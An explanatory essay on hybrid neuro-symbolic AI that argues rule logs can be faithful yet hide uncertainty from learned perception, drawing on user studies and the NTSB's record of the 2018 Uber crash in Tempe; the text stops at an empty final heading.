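# How symbolic decision logs can hide opacity inherited from learned perception

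## Rules that act on learned labels

A hybrid AI system combines a neural network with rules that people write and can read. The network, which engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line, turns sensor data into labels such as "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "school bus", and the rules turn those labels into actions. Researchers also call such systems neuro-symbolic because they combine a neural network with rules that work on symbols. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, and related designs appear in medical imaging and robotics.

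Learned perception and symbolic rules make up for each other's weaknesses. Nobody has written rules that reliably pick out a person from several million pixel values, but trained networks do it routinely. A rule such as "stop at a red light" fits on one line, and an engineer can read, test and change it. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) presents the field as a response to two problems: logic alone copes badly with raw sensor data, and networks alone offer few guarantees and little insight into why an input led to an output. Software can also record every rule that ran and every fact it ran on. This record, the rule log, is a large part of the design's appeal to anyone who has to account for a decision afterwards.

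### One decision and its log

An imaginary car has a camera and a single rule, R1: if pedestrian(x) and in_path(x) then brake. Pedestrian(x) is a predicate, a statement about an object x that is true or false and that a rule can test.

The camera delivers an image. The learned part of the system, perception, finds a region that it treats as one object, gives it an identifier, obj17, and estimates its position and speed. It also computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class in its vocabulary, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. (The score is a probability only if tests have shown that it behaves like one, a property that engineers call calibration.) The software now asserts pedestrian(obj17) as a fact. From the object's estimated position and the car's planned route it asserts in_path(obj17) as well. The rule engine compares the two facts with the two conditions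 of R1, finds a match and sends the brake command. The log of the decision has four lines:

```
12.40 s   fact     pedestrian(obj17)
12.40 s   fact     in_path(obj17)
12.41 s   rule     R1 ran with x = obj17
12.41 s   action   brake
```

A reader can check this without training in machine learning. R1 requires two facts, both are present, and the action is the one R1 prescribes. But all four lines cover only what happened after perception. The first line gives the word "pedestrian" but not the millions of multiplications that produced it from the image.

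### Forms of the design

Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI "a family of frameworks". Mättas, Järv and Tammet define it more narrowly in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, counting a method only when its training or use directly involves explicit symbols with defined operations on them. The braking rule meets that condition because the rule engine runs on every decision.

One approach feeds neural predicates into a logic program. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for doing this and tested it on handwritten digits. A network supplies the predicate digit(image, number), and a one-line rule adds the numbers, so pictures of a 3 and a 5 yield 8. The rule has no access to how the network recognizes a 5. The paper describes the neural predicates as an interface at which each side treats the other "as a black box".

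Concept bottleneck models have a similar structure. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the prediction as f(g(x)). A network g maps the input x to concepts that people have named in advance, and a second function f computes the answer from those concepts alone. In the paper's medical example, g reads a knee x-ray and predicts ten clinical findings, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f grades the severity of the arthritis. Although f is usually learned rather than written as a rule, it depends on its inputs in the same way as R1. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bird photograph. The model misses the concept "striped chest" and names the wrong species. When a user switches that concept on, f gives the right species without being changed.

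For accidents, the most important system of this kind is the driving stack, the chain of programs that runs a vehicle. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical version. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds; a prediction module forecasts their paths over several seconds; a planner chooses a trajectory; and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and braking. Torc, a company that automates trucks, uses the term "AV 1.0" for the generation that began in the mid-2010s, which combined learned perception with rule-based prediction and planning. An object's class can matter a great deal in such a stack, because the later modules may predict different behaviour for a pedestrian than for a parked car.

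### How much of it remains in driving

Autonomous driving relies less than it did on rules that act on learned labels. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the decisive change to 2024 and 2025, when end-to-end networks, which engineers train as a whole to go from sensor data to driving actions, began to outperform modular stacks. One cause was the number of rare situations, for which engineers could keep adding rules for years. Another was that modules pass on abstractions, such as labels, instead of the original sensor data. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that planners in a modular stack may work on delayed or discretised abstractions that discard information present in the original sensor stream.

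Tesla went furthest in publicly moving away from hand-written rules. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with one network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Elluswamy, giving as one reason that "codifying human values was really difficult". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the same approach. If a network really does go straight from pixels to steering, it need not produce a line such as pedestrian(obj17), so the system is still opaque, but there is no rule log to hide that.

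However, the term "end-to-end" covers much more than that pure case. Guan and colleagues call it overloaded and apply it to many systems that keep representations of objects, maps of occupied space and safety filters. These systems count as end-to-end because engineers train the intermediate parts to improve the final driving plan. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) uses the name "modular end-to-end" for designs that keep perception, prediction and planning within one trainable system.

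Several companies also keep explicit structure on purpose. The components of the model in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed verbal meaning. The model also produces objects, semantic attributes and road elements. Waymo uses this readable output to check correctness and safety during driving, among other things. A separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory that the learned driver proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer tests plans against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and does not make clear in either post how much of it consists of written rules.

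General Motors uses a similar design. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a shared network whose decoders produce object tracks and maps that people can read. The tracks and maps go to the component that generates trajectories and to guardrails that enforce physics, drivable space and safety margins. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end network for the core driving alongside a "parallel classical safety stack". Torc keeps hand-coded guardrails around its learned modules. Aurora, which also automates trucks, took this position earlier. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) described hard rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, as fixed constraints on a driving system that otherwise learns from human experts.

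These are companies' accounts of their own products, and they also argue against competitors. Axios remarks that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour a company with Waymo's head start. Still, the accounts agree that rules planned the manoeuvre in the AV 1.0 stack, while in newer designs a network usually proposes it and an explicit layer, if there is one, can constrain or reject the proposal. That layer still takes its facts from perception. A rule requiring a wider margin around pedestrians depends on the label "pedestrian", and a rule that only forbids collisions with any object depends on perception having found the object. What follows about labels and logs therefore applies in full to the older stacks and to the checking layers of the newer ones, so far as those layers test labels or detections, but not to a network without such a layer.

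### Faithful to the computation, right about the world

An explanation of a decision can be good in two separate ways, by being faithful or by being plausible. A faithful explanation correctly reports what the system computed and what the decision depended on. The usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) paper on language-processing models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but does not reflect how the model arrived at its forecast, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

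Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using a task's correct answers to test whether an explanation is faithful. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake describes how the model made it. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful to a wrong decision.

The braking log does well by this standard. Most explanations of neural networks are approximations that someone constructs afterward, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable and prefer to speak of degrees. The rule engine writes its log as it runs, so the log records the steps the rules took. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherent interpretability" is a claim to verify, and some hybrid systems would not live up to it. For example, in a design like GM's, where the trajectory generator reads embeddings as well as decoded objects, a log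 of the objects alone would omit part of what the trajectory depended on. Concept bottleneck models can have a related fault. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that information about the image can leak past the named concepts, and the second stage may then rely on that information instead. The imaginary car has neither problem because R1 reads only two true-or-false facts, so its log is about as faithful to the rule stage as a log can be.

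The reliability of a label is how often labels of that kind, under those conditions, match what is actually there. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish reliability from faithfulness. In their analysis, faithfulness is a descriptive judgment that compares an explanation with a model, while reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes. Only reliability gives someone a reason to believe the next prediction, because that reason comes from the record of past agreement with the world, and no amount of detail about the model's inner workings can replace that record. The braking example needs only this distinction, though Oh and Jin write about scientific models and mainly argue that even both properties together do not reveal how a natural phenomenon works.

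Suppose that on Monday obj17 is a woman crossing the street, and the car rightly brakes. On Tuesday obj17 is a life-size photograph of a runner on the back of a van. Perception again outputs "pedestrian", the software asserts the same two facts, R1 runs, and the car brakes hard in moving traffic. The two logs are identical except for the times, and both are faithful because the system did exactly what the four lines describe. If perception instead labels a man crouching to tie a shoelace "debris", the software never asserts pedestrian(obj17), R1 does not run, and the car fails to brake for a person. That log is also faithful, since it correctly contains no braking entry.

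One mistake does not make perception unreliable, because reliability is a rate. The label "pedestrian" might be right 999 times in 1,000 in that light and at that distance, with the photograph a rare exception, or it might be right only seven times in ten. An investigator, or anyone deciding whether to allow the system on the road, would judge these two cases very differently, but the four lines would be the same in both. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write that explanations drawn from the rules of such systems are "faithful to the explicit symbolic computation", though they leave open where the network's symbols came from. A symbol also may not mean what its name suggests, since a network can reach correct decisions with symbols that stand for something else. Marra and colleagues add that the guarantees of shields,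 which are rule layers that block unsafe actions, hold only under assumptions about perception.

Readable labels can still help people catch errors. In one study by Bogani and colleagues, 363 participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. On the emails that the model misjudged, participants who saw only its verdict were right 55 percent of the time, while those who also saw the concepts it had detected, such as "time pressure", were right 68 percent of the time. But every participant could also read the email and compare the concepts with the text. Someone who reads a rule log after a crash can't check the label this way unless a camera recording survives.

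## What a rule log proves and what is lost before the first rule runs

The four lines of the braking log prove that, given two facts and one rule, the car had to brake. Let F be the set of facts that the software asserted, which here contains pedestrian(obj17) and in_path(obj17). Let R be the set of rules in force, which here contains R1, and let a be the action, here "brake". The log shows that a follows from F under R, written F, R ⊢ a. Anyone can repeat the derivation and get the same result, as long as the log is complete and R is the set of rules that the car was actually running.

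This guarantee is conditional. If every fact in F is true and R prescribes the right action for that situation, then a is the right action. In logic, an argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when its premises are also true. A rule log can show that a decision was valid but not that it was sound, because nothing in the log checks pedestrian(obj17) against what was on the street.

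Formal proofs about the rules have the same limit. An engineer could prove that a car running R1 always brakes when pedestrian(x) and in_path(x) hold for some object x. A car with its camera covered would also satisfy that statement, because it would never assert either fact and so would never meet the condition for braking.

Marra and colleagues note that an explanation drawn from the rules does not cover how the network produced the symbols, and that explaining this takes other methods, such as tracing circuits inside the network. They similarly note that a formal guarantee covers what the user wants only if the formal specification captures it and the model's computations are consistent with the meaning of the symbols.

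### From scores to a fact

Between the sensor and the first line of the log, the software converts a large amount of graded evidence into a statement that is either present or absent. This takes several steps, and nearly all of them discard some of that evidence. The details and order vary between systems, but a typical camera detector with a tracker works roughly as follows.

For each candidate region of the image, the network computes a raw score for every class in its vocabulary. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the vocabulary has three classes and the region that will become obj17 scores 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.0 for bicycle and −2.0 for debris. The network has reduced thousands of pixel values to three numbers, and later steps cannot recover the person's posture or clothing from them.

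The software then normalises the raw scores so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, raises e to the power of each raw score z and divides by the total: p(class i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The region gets 0.72 for pedestrian, 0.27 for bicycle and 0.01 for debris. Softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, because only the differences between them affect the result. Raw scores of −4.0, −5.0 and −8.0, which are low for every class, also give 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. An object that resembles nothing in the training data can therefore come out as a fairly confident pedestrian. (Some detectors score each class separately with a different function, which loses nothing at this step.)

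A detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for one object, so the software then keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box that overlaps it too much. It measures overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. This usually removes only duplicates, but it can also remove the box around a different person. Suppose two people are walking almost side by side, each in a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, with one box shifted 30 pixels to the right. The boxes share 14,000 pixels and together cover 26,000, an overlap of 0.54. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring person's box as a duplicate.

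A threshold then removes weak candidates. With a threshold of 0.5, a box that scores 0.49 disappears along with its score. Concept bottleneck models apply the same kind of cut. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that outputs each concept as a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 separating "present" from "not present". In the user studies by Bogani and colleagues, the display showed each concept in one of only two states, with a blue box if the model had detected it and a grey box if it had not.

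Next, a tracker links boxes across successive images. It predicts where each known object should be and attaches the box that fits best, and it usually confirms a new object only after several matches. This step loses the other possible pairings and the record of images in which an object had no match. If confirmation requires three matches in five images, an object detected in three of them and an object detected in all five both count as confirmed.

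The system must also give the tracked object one class, although the object's scores may have changed from image to image. Suppose that over five images obj17 scored 0.62, 0.45, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.55 for pedestrian, and 0.35, 0.52, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.41 for bicycle. The averages are 0.52 and 0.44, so a system that averages chooses "pedestrian". That result leaves out the runner-up and the fact that "bicycle" scored higher in two of the five images. The record of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe shows that switching between classes does happen on the road.

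Finally, the software asserts pedestrian(obj17). A predicate in ordinary logic can only be true or false, so the assertion omits the score, along with the number of images, the sensor and the model version. Manufacturers may store all of this in a separate perception log, and probabilistic rule languages can carry the score into the rules, but an ordinary rule log contains none of it. The table shows the last steps for two objects.

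| | Man in daylight | Shape in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Score for pedestrian | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Score for bicycle | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Passes a threshold of 0.50 | yes | yes |
| Line in the log | pedestrian(obj17) | pedestrian(obj17) |

Suppose tests have shown that this network's scores match how often it is right. Among 1,000 log lines that began as scores of 0.99, about 10 would then be false. Among 1,000 that began as 0.51, about 490 would be false, and a reader could not tell the two sets apart from the log. If the shape in the rain had scored 0.49 for pedestrian instead, the evidence would have been almost the same, but the log would have had no line for it and R1 would not have run.

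Engineers have good reasons for discarding so much information. R1 would be much harder to check if it depended on five images and three classes. A single threshold also lets engineers choose, after testing, how many false alarms they will accept to miss fewer people. But the reasons for trusting a particular label are then outside the rule log.

### An object that perception misses

Unlike a false label, a missed object usually leaves no line in the log that someone can question. Suppose the car has a second rule, R2, which keeps the current speed if there is no x for which pedestrian(x) and in_path(x) hold. To apply R2, the rule engine needs a criterion for concluding that there is no such pedestrian. Many rule systems treat any statement that they cannot find or derive as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption.

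The closed-world assumption, that anything not listed as a fact is false, is reasonable when the list is complete. If an airline's timetable has no flight at noon, there is no flight at noon, because the airline decides which flights exist. A perception system lists only the people it detects in the street, who may not be everyone there, so under this assumption the rules treat anyone it missed as absent.

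As a result, different situations produce the same log. The street may be empty. A man may be standing behind a parked van where the camera cannot see him, or he may be in full view but have scored 0.49. In all three cases the software creates no pedestrian fact, so R1 does not run and R2 keeps the car at its current speed. If the system logs only rules that change something, the log may have no entry at all.

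More detailed logging would help only with objects that perception detected. If the engine recorded every failed condition as well as the rules that ran, the log could include the line "pedestrian(obj17): not satisfied" for the crouching man whom perception labelled "debris". A man whom perception never detected has no identifier, so the engine would have no condition to test or record for him.

Research on rule-based systems has run into a related difficulty in explaining why a system did nothing. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) sorts the situations that confuse users by comparing what happened (the fact) with what the user expected (the foil). In one of them, the user expected an action and the system did nothing, so the fact is "nothing". The paper gives two possible causes. Either the expected rule's conditions were not met, or the rule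 no longer exists, perhaps because someone deleted it. For the missed pedestrian, the explanation would be that R1's conditions were not met, which is correct but would be equally correct if the street were empty.

Engineers can write rules that treat absence more carefully. A rule could slow the car whenever the sensors have not covered the lane ahead, which would separate cases where they detected nothing from cases where they could not see the lane. The rule would need a further fact, such as observed(lane), which perception would also have to supply. It would help with the man behind the van if the software recognised the blind spot, but not with the man who scored 0.49, because the camera did cover the place where he stood.

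### What a rule log is good for

None of this makes rule logs useless. They do several things that a record of a single large network's inputs and outputs cannot do.

The most important use of a rule log is to separate faults in the rules from faults in the labels. Suppose a car hits a man and a video shows him in its path. If the log records that he was a pedestrian and in the car's path but contains no brake command, the fault lies in the rules or in the engine that runs them. If pedestrian(x) never appears, the braking rule R1 could not run, and investigators turn to perception. If the facts are right and the car followed a bad rule, the log identifies the rule and an engineer can rewrite it. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering has no intermediate facts that would let investigators separate these faults.

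A rule log also allows replay. A deterministic rule engine gives the same action whenever it receives the same facts, so investigators can rerun a decision from a small text file and then change one thing. Suppose the log first records the two facts at 12.40 seconds, but the video shows the woman stepping into the car's path at 11.20. Investigators can move both facts to 11.20 and run R1 again. The brake command then comes 1.2 seconds earlier, in which time a car moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels 18 metres. They can also run a proposed new rule on thousands of old logs before any car uses it. These tests start from recorded or edited facts, so they test the rules but not perception.

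Rules can even expose some false labels. For example, a simple rule can flag a pedestrian recorded as moving at 90 km/h. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical example in which a rule-based expert system checked data that the language model GPT-4 had extracted from scan reports. In deciding which patients belonged in a study, the combination reached an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum on this measure of accuracy, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 alone. This works when a mistake conflicts with something else that the rules can test, but labeling a photograph of a runner on the back of a slow van as a pedestrian may create no such conflict.

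The last benefit is that a person can correct a label. Marra and colleagues point out that users can fix errors in the trace of a decision, and that engineers may then use the corrections to improve the network. Bogani and colleagues tested correction with 342 people who had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Some of them could switch the model's concepts on and off, and they changed a concept 33 percent of the time when the model had it wrong and 5 percent of the time when it was right. They classified 88 percent of the birds correctly when they had made a change and 79 percent when they had not. The researchers had chosen photographs that clearly showed every relevant feature. In their study of fraudulent emails, where a concept such as "time pressure" is a matter of judgment, people also mostly changed concepts the model had wrong, but this did not make them more accurate. In both studies,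 about a third of those who could change concepts never did.

Correcting a label changes the decision only if the second stage responds to it. Furby and colleagues gave 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology a model that named clinical signs in a photograph and then judged whether the skin condition was malignant. Seven of the 12 made 93 adjustments to the signs, and only 14 of these changed the model's judgment. This is partly because about half of the adjustments were explorations rather than firm corrections, but the second stage was also a learned function that may have given those signs little weight. A written rule is better here because adding pedestrian(obj17) always makes R1 run if in_path(obj17) is already present.

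Guo and colleagues use benefits like these to make a general case for auditing. They rate several families of neuro-symbolic design on verification, traceability and correction, and give designs in which a network feeds rules a "high" for both traceability and correction. They call the reasoning phase of such a system "a Glass Box" and write that "any error can be traced definitively to a specific failure point", meaning either a wrong concept or a wrong rule. That is true only if the auditor has evidence from outside the log. The imaginary car left the same log for the photograph as for the woman, so someone who has only the log cannot trace the error, or even find out that there was one. Having a video as well makes the error easy to trace, which is a real advantage of these designs.

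The survey already describes most of this limit. It rates the same designs "low" for verification because nobody can guarantee that the network will recognize, say, a red wing in all lighting conditions. It also warns that an auditor cannot trust a log if the model's actual computation deviates from the logic it displays. That warning concerns faithfulness, however, and the braking log is faithful but doesn't show whether the label was right. The survey goes further for autonomous systems, arguing that 99 percent safety is not enough and that designers should aim for mathematical proof. A proof about rules is useful, but if the facts it starts from are true 99 percent of the time, its conclusions about the street are still statistical.

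### Do readers take an exact log for an accurate one?

A careful reader could treat each fact in a log as a claim to check, but few experiments have tested directly whether people reading rule logs do this. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. Rule sets and decision trees were the most common form of explanation, but few of the studies involved human subjects. The evidence therefore comes mostly from similar cases, in which people see an AI's verdict together with some of the steps behind it.

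Some people notice the gap without prompting. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a project on explaining AI to its end users, one participant valued rules because they explain the logic behind a decision. Another comment, about a rule for recognizing birds, was that "it doesn't really show you the bird that you were looking at". These individual remarks do not show how people act on a wrong answer.

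*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 240 people. Each participant looked at 16 advertisements for used cars, with photographs and technical data, and decided whether each price was reasonable. An AI also judged each price and was wrong about four. Half the participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. The other half also saw two intermediate assessments by the AI, one based on the photographs and one on the technical data. Some participants in each half also got explanations in words.

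The intermediate assessments made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right. The share who followed correct advice rose from 69.8 to 74.7 percent, and the share who overruled wrong advice fell from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. The explanations in words also raised agreement with correct advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but had no detectable effect on how often people overruled wrong advice. Overall accuracy ranged from 61.8 percent among people shown only the verdict to 66.9 percent among those shown everything, so every group did worse than the AI, which was right 75 percent of the time.

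The increase came from the cases where the two intermediate assessments agreed. Mishra and colleagues had selected the advertisements so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. Agreement therefore carried no information about accuracy, but people still treated it as support. This was a deliberately hard case, since agreement does carry some information in many real systems. It is still relevant to rule logs, because the engine derives the action from the facts, so the two always fit together, even when the facts are false. If readers respond to that fit as these participants responded to agreement, a log will make wrong decisions more convincing as well as right ones.

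An older experiment also suggests this. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) showed 165 people the output of a network that classifies images. People rated the network's misclassifications as more correct when the output included examples to justify them. Even with the examples, trust in the system fell sharply as errors became more frequent.

People find missing steps especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people online and gave each of them one moral scenario with a picture, an AI's verdict and the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and added a single error to the rest. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69.0 percent of participants caught a contradiction and 66.3 percent caught an invented detail, but only 39.4 percent caught an omission. When the reasoning was intact, 15.5 percent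 still reported an error. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

A missing step in an argument differs from a missing pedestrian, and some participants may have thought the step too obvious to need stating. But omissions are probably harder to catch in both cases for the same reason. Readers can see a contradiction or an invention on the page, but they need another source to know what was left out. AI models had the same trouble. Six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught between 30 and 68 percent of the omissions. When Park and colleagues told a model to look specifically for omissions, detection rose to 90 percent, but the model also reported errors in half of the intact examples.

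The same experiment varied how certain the AI sounded. Participants detected errors in 50.4 percent of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5 percent when it used words such as "definitely". Their trust in the system hardly changed. A line such as pedestrian(obj17) contains no hedge, whatever the score behind it, so it gives readers no cue to doubt the fact. No one seems to have tested whether bare notation affects readers as confident prose does.

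People sometimes prefer a layout that makes errors harder for them to judge. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people inspect a language model's reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted mistake. With the most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, participants located 57.1 percent of the planted mistakes and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent of the correct examples. With a plain sequence of steps, the figures were 95.5 percent and 7.7 percent. The groups were small, and the researchers could not plant errors in every format for every task. A rule log looks more like the plain sequence, so the result is mildly encouraging for finding faults in rules. It is less informative about faults in labels, because participants could compare each step with the original problem.

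The strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading comes from Bogani and colleagues, whose display was the closest of these to a label with a rule behind it. In their email study, seeing the detected concepts helped people resist the model's errors. In the sparrow study, the differences on the model's errors were not statistically significant. Concepts did not simply make the system more persuasive, since in both studies people who had actively changed concepts rated the model's ability to outperform a novice lower than people who saw only its verdict did. A plausible reason for the contrast with the used cars is that a participant can check "striped chest" by looking at the bird, whereas "the photographs suggest a reasonable price" is itself a verdict.

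## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, read from its own record

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that ATG had fitted with its own automated driving system, the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human doing the driving. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A table in that report lists the system's labels, predicted paths and actions in the last seconds before impact, so it can be read much like the imaginary car's log.

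The rules in ATG's system are better documented than the classifier. The NTSB describes a perception process that combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and gave some sensors priority, but it does not specify what kind of model chose the classes. *Inside a Self-Driving Uber* (Ranney, 2018), presented twelve days before the crash, describes the software as a chain of perception, prediction, planning and control, with "Update ML Models" as a step before new versions reached the cars. An undated Uber engineering post lists perception among the components that use machine-learning models. *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for the crash, also describes learned components that detected and classified objects. The labels therefore almost certainly came from learned models, but these sources do not establish that the classifier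 was a neural network.

### From first detection to impact

The system had four classes for a detected object: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other", which meant unknown. The table below condenses the NTSB's.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static | none |
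| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between static and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane | emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
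| 0.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane | audible alert, plan to slow gradually |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 107 metres ahead, crossing the left-turn lanes. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the system treated her as a new object with no known speed. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the system had labelled her a "vehicle" for long enough to predict her movement. It generally predicted that vehicles would follow their lane, so it predicted that she would continue in the lane beside the car.

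At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to pass the object on its right. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the car would have steered into her path. The plan made sense only for a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, it was no longer possible. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had slowed from almost 45 mph only because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction.

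Summaries of the crash can obscure how unstable the labels were. *Savvy* (2024), which proposes an architecture for automated vehicles, gives the sequence as unknown object, then vehicle, and finally bicycle, so the classification seems to settle. In the NTSB's table, the label went back to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, and it was never "pedestrian".

### Three rules that led to inaction

One rule discarded an object's tracking history, the list of its earlier positions, whenever its label changed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the car treated Herzberg as a new object each time. A single position gives no direction of travel. The system had detected her in the turning lanes 5.6 seconds before impact, and by 3.9 seconds she had entered the left through lane. Together, those positions would have shown that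 she was moving sideways, but the software did not combine them.

Another rule covered objects labelled "other". Since the system had not identified them, it gave them no goal, meaning the place where objects of a given class typically head. It treated their current position as fixed and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Treating an object as stationary because its destination is unknown resembles the closed-world assumption, under which a rule engine treats an unlisted pedestrian as absent.

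The last rule was called action suppression. ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing braking faster than 5 m/s³ (jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes). When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the system braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

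ATG told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. A mailing-list message by Driscoll (2019), *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, quotes the safety engineer Peter Ladkin, who found some merit in such reasons because a car that often brakes for no visible cause is likely to be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in ATG's records, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms. The rule was partly a response to unreliable perception. But it imposed a one-second wait on every emergency, whatever the evidence, and in Tempe the sensors had been detecting something in the road for more than four seconds.

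All three rules ran as designed, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The decision not to act was valid in the sense used earlier, because it followed from the system's rules and labels, but it was not sound.

A steadier label might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had held and some history was available, yet the system still predicted a path along the lane. The system also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their observed speed, but only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians, so even a correct label could have failed in the same way if it was intermittent.

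### How much room the car had

A rough calculation illustrates the effect of the delay. It assumes that braking starts as soon as the system decides to brake and then follows ATG's limits exactly, so it does not reconstruct the actual crash.

At 2.6 seconds the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or about 20 m/s. With full braking of 7 m/s² from the first instant, the stopping distance is v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres. The jerk limit makes it longer, because braking that grows by 5 m/s³ takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength:

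- Distance while braking builds up: 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 ≈ 25.7 metres
- Speed at the end of the build-up: 20 − 5 × 1.4²/2 = 15.1 m/s
- Distance from there to a stop: 15.1²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres
- Total: about 42 metres

The speeds in the NTSB's table imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before impact, and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. At 2.6 seconds it could have stopped with about 8 metres to spare, and such a stop remained possible until roughly 2.2 seconds. At 1.2 seconds it needed about 27 metres to stop, even with instant full braking. This is consistent with the NTSB's finding that the car could no longer avoid the collision within the system's limits.

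The same method gives a rough estimate of how much action suppression mattered. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds under its own jerk limit, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39, or at about 23 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted later. A lower speed could have made her injuries less severe, but by these estimates it was already too late to stop when action suppression began. The last chance to stop passed while the system was still predicting that the object would stay still or keep to its lane. Predicting a collision by 2.6 seconds would have left enough room to stop, but the calculation cannot show that a system with the full tracking history would have made that prediction.

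### What the published table leaves out

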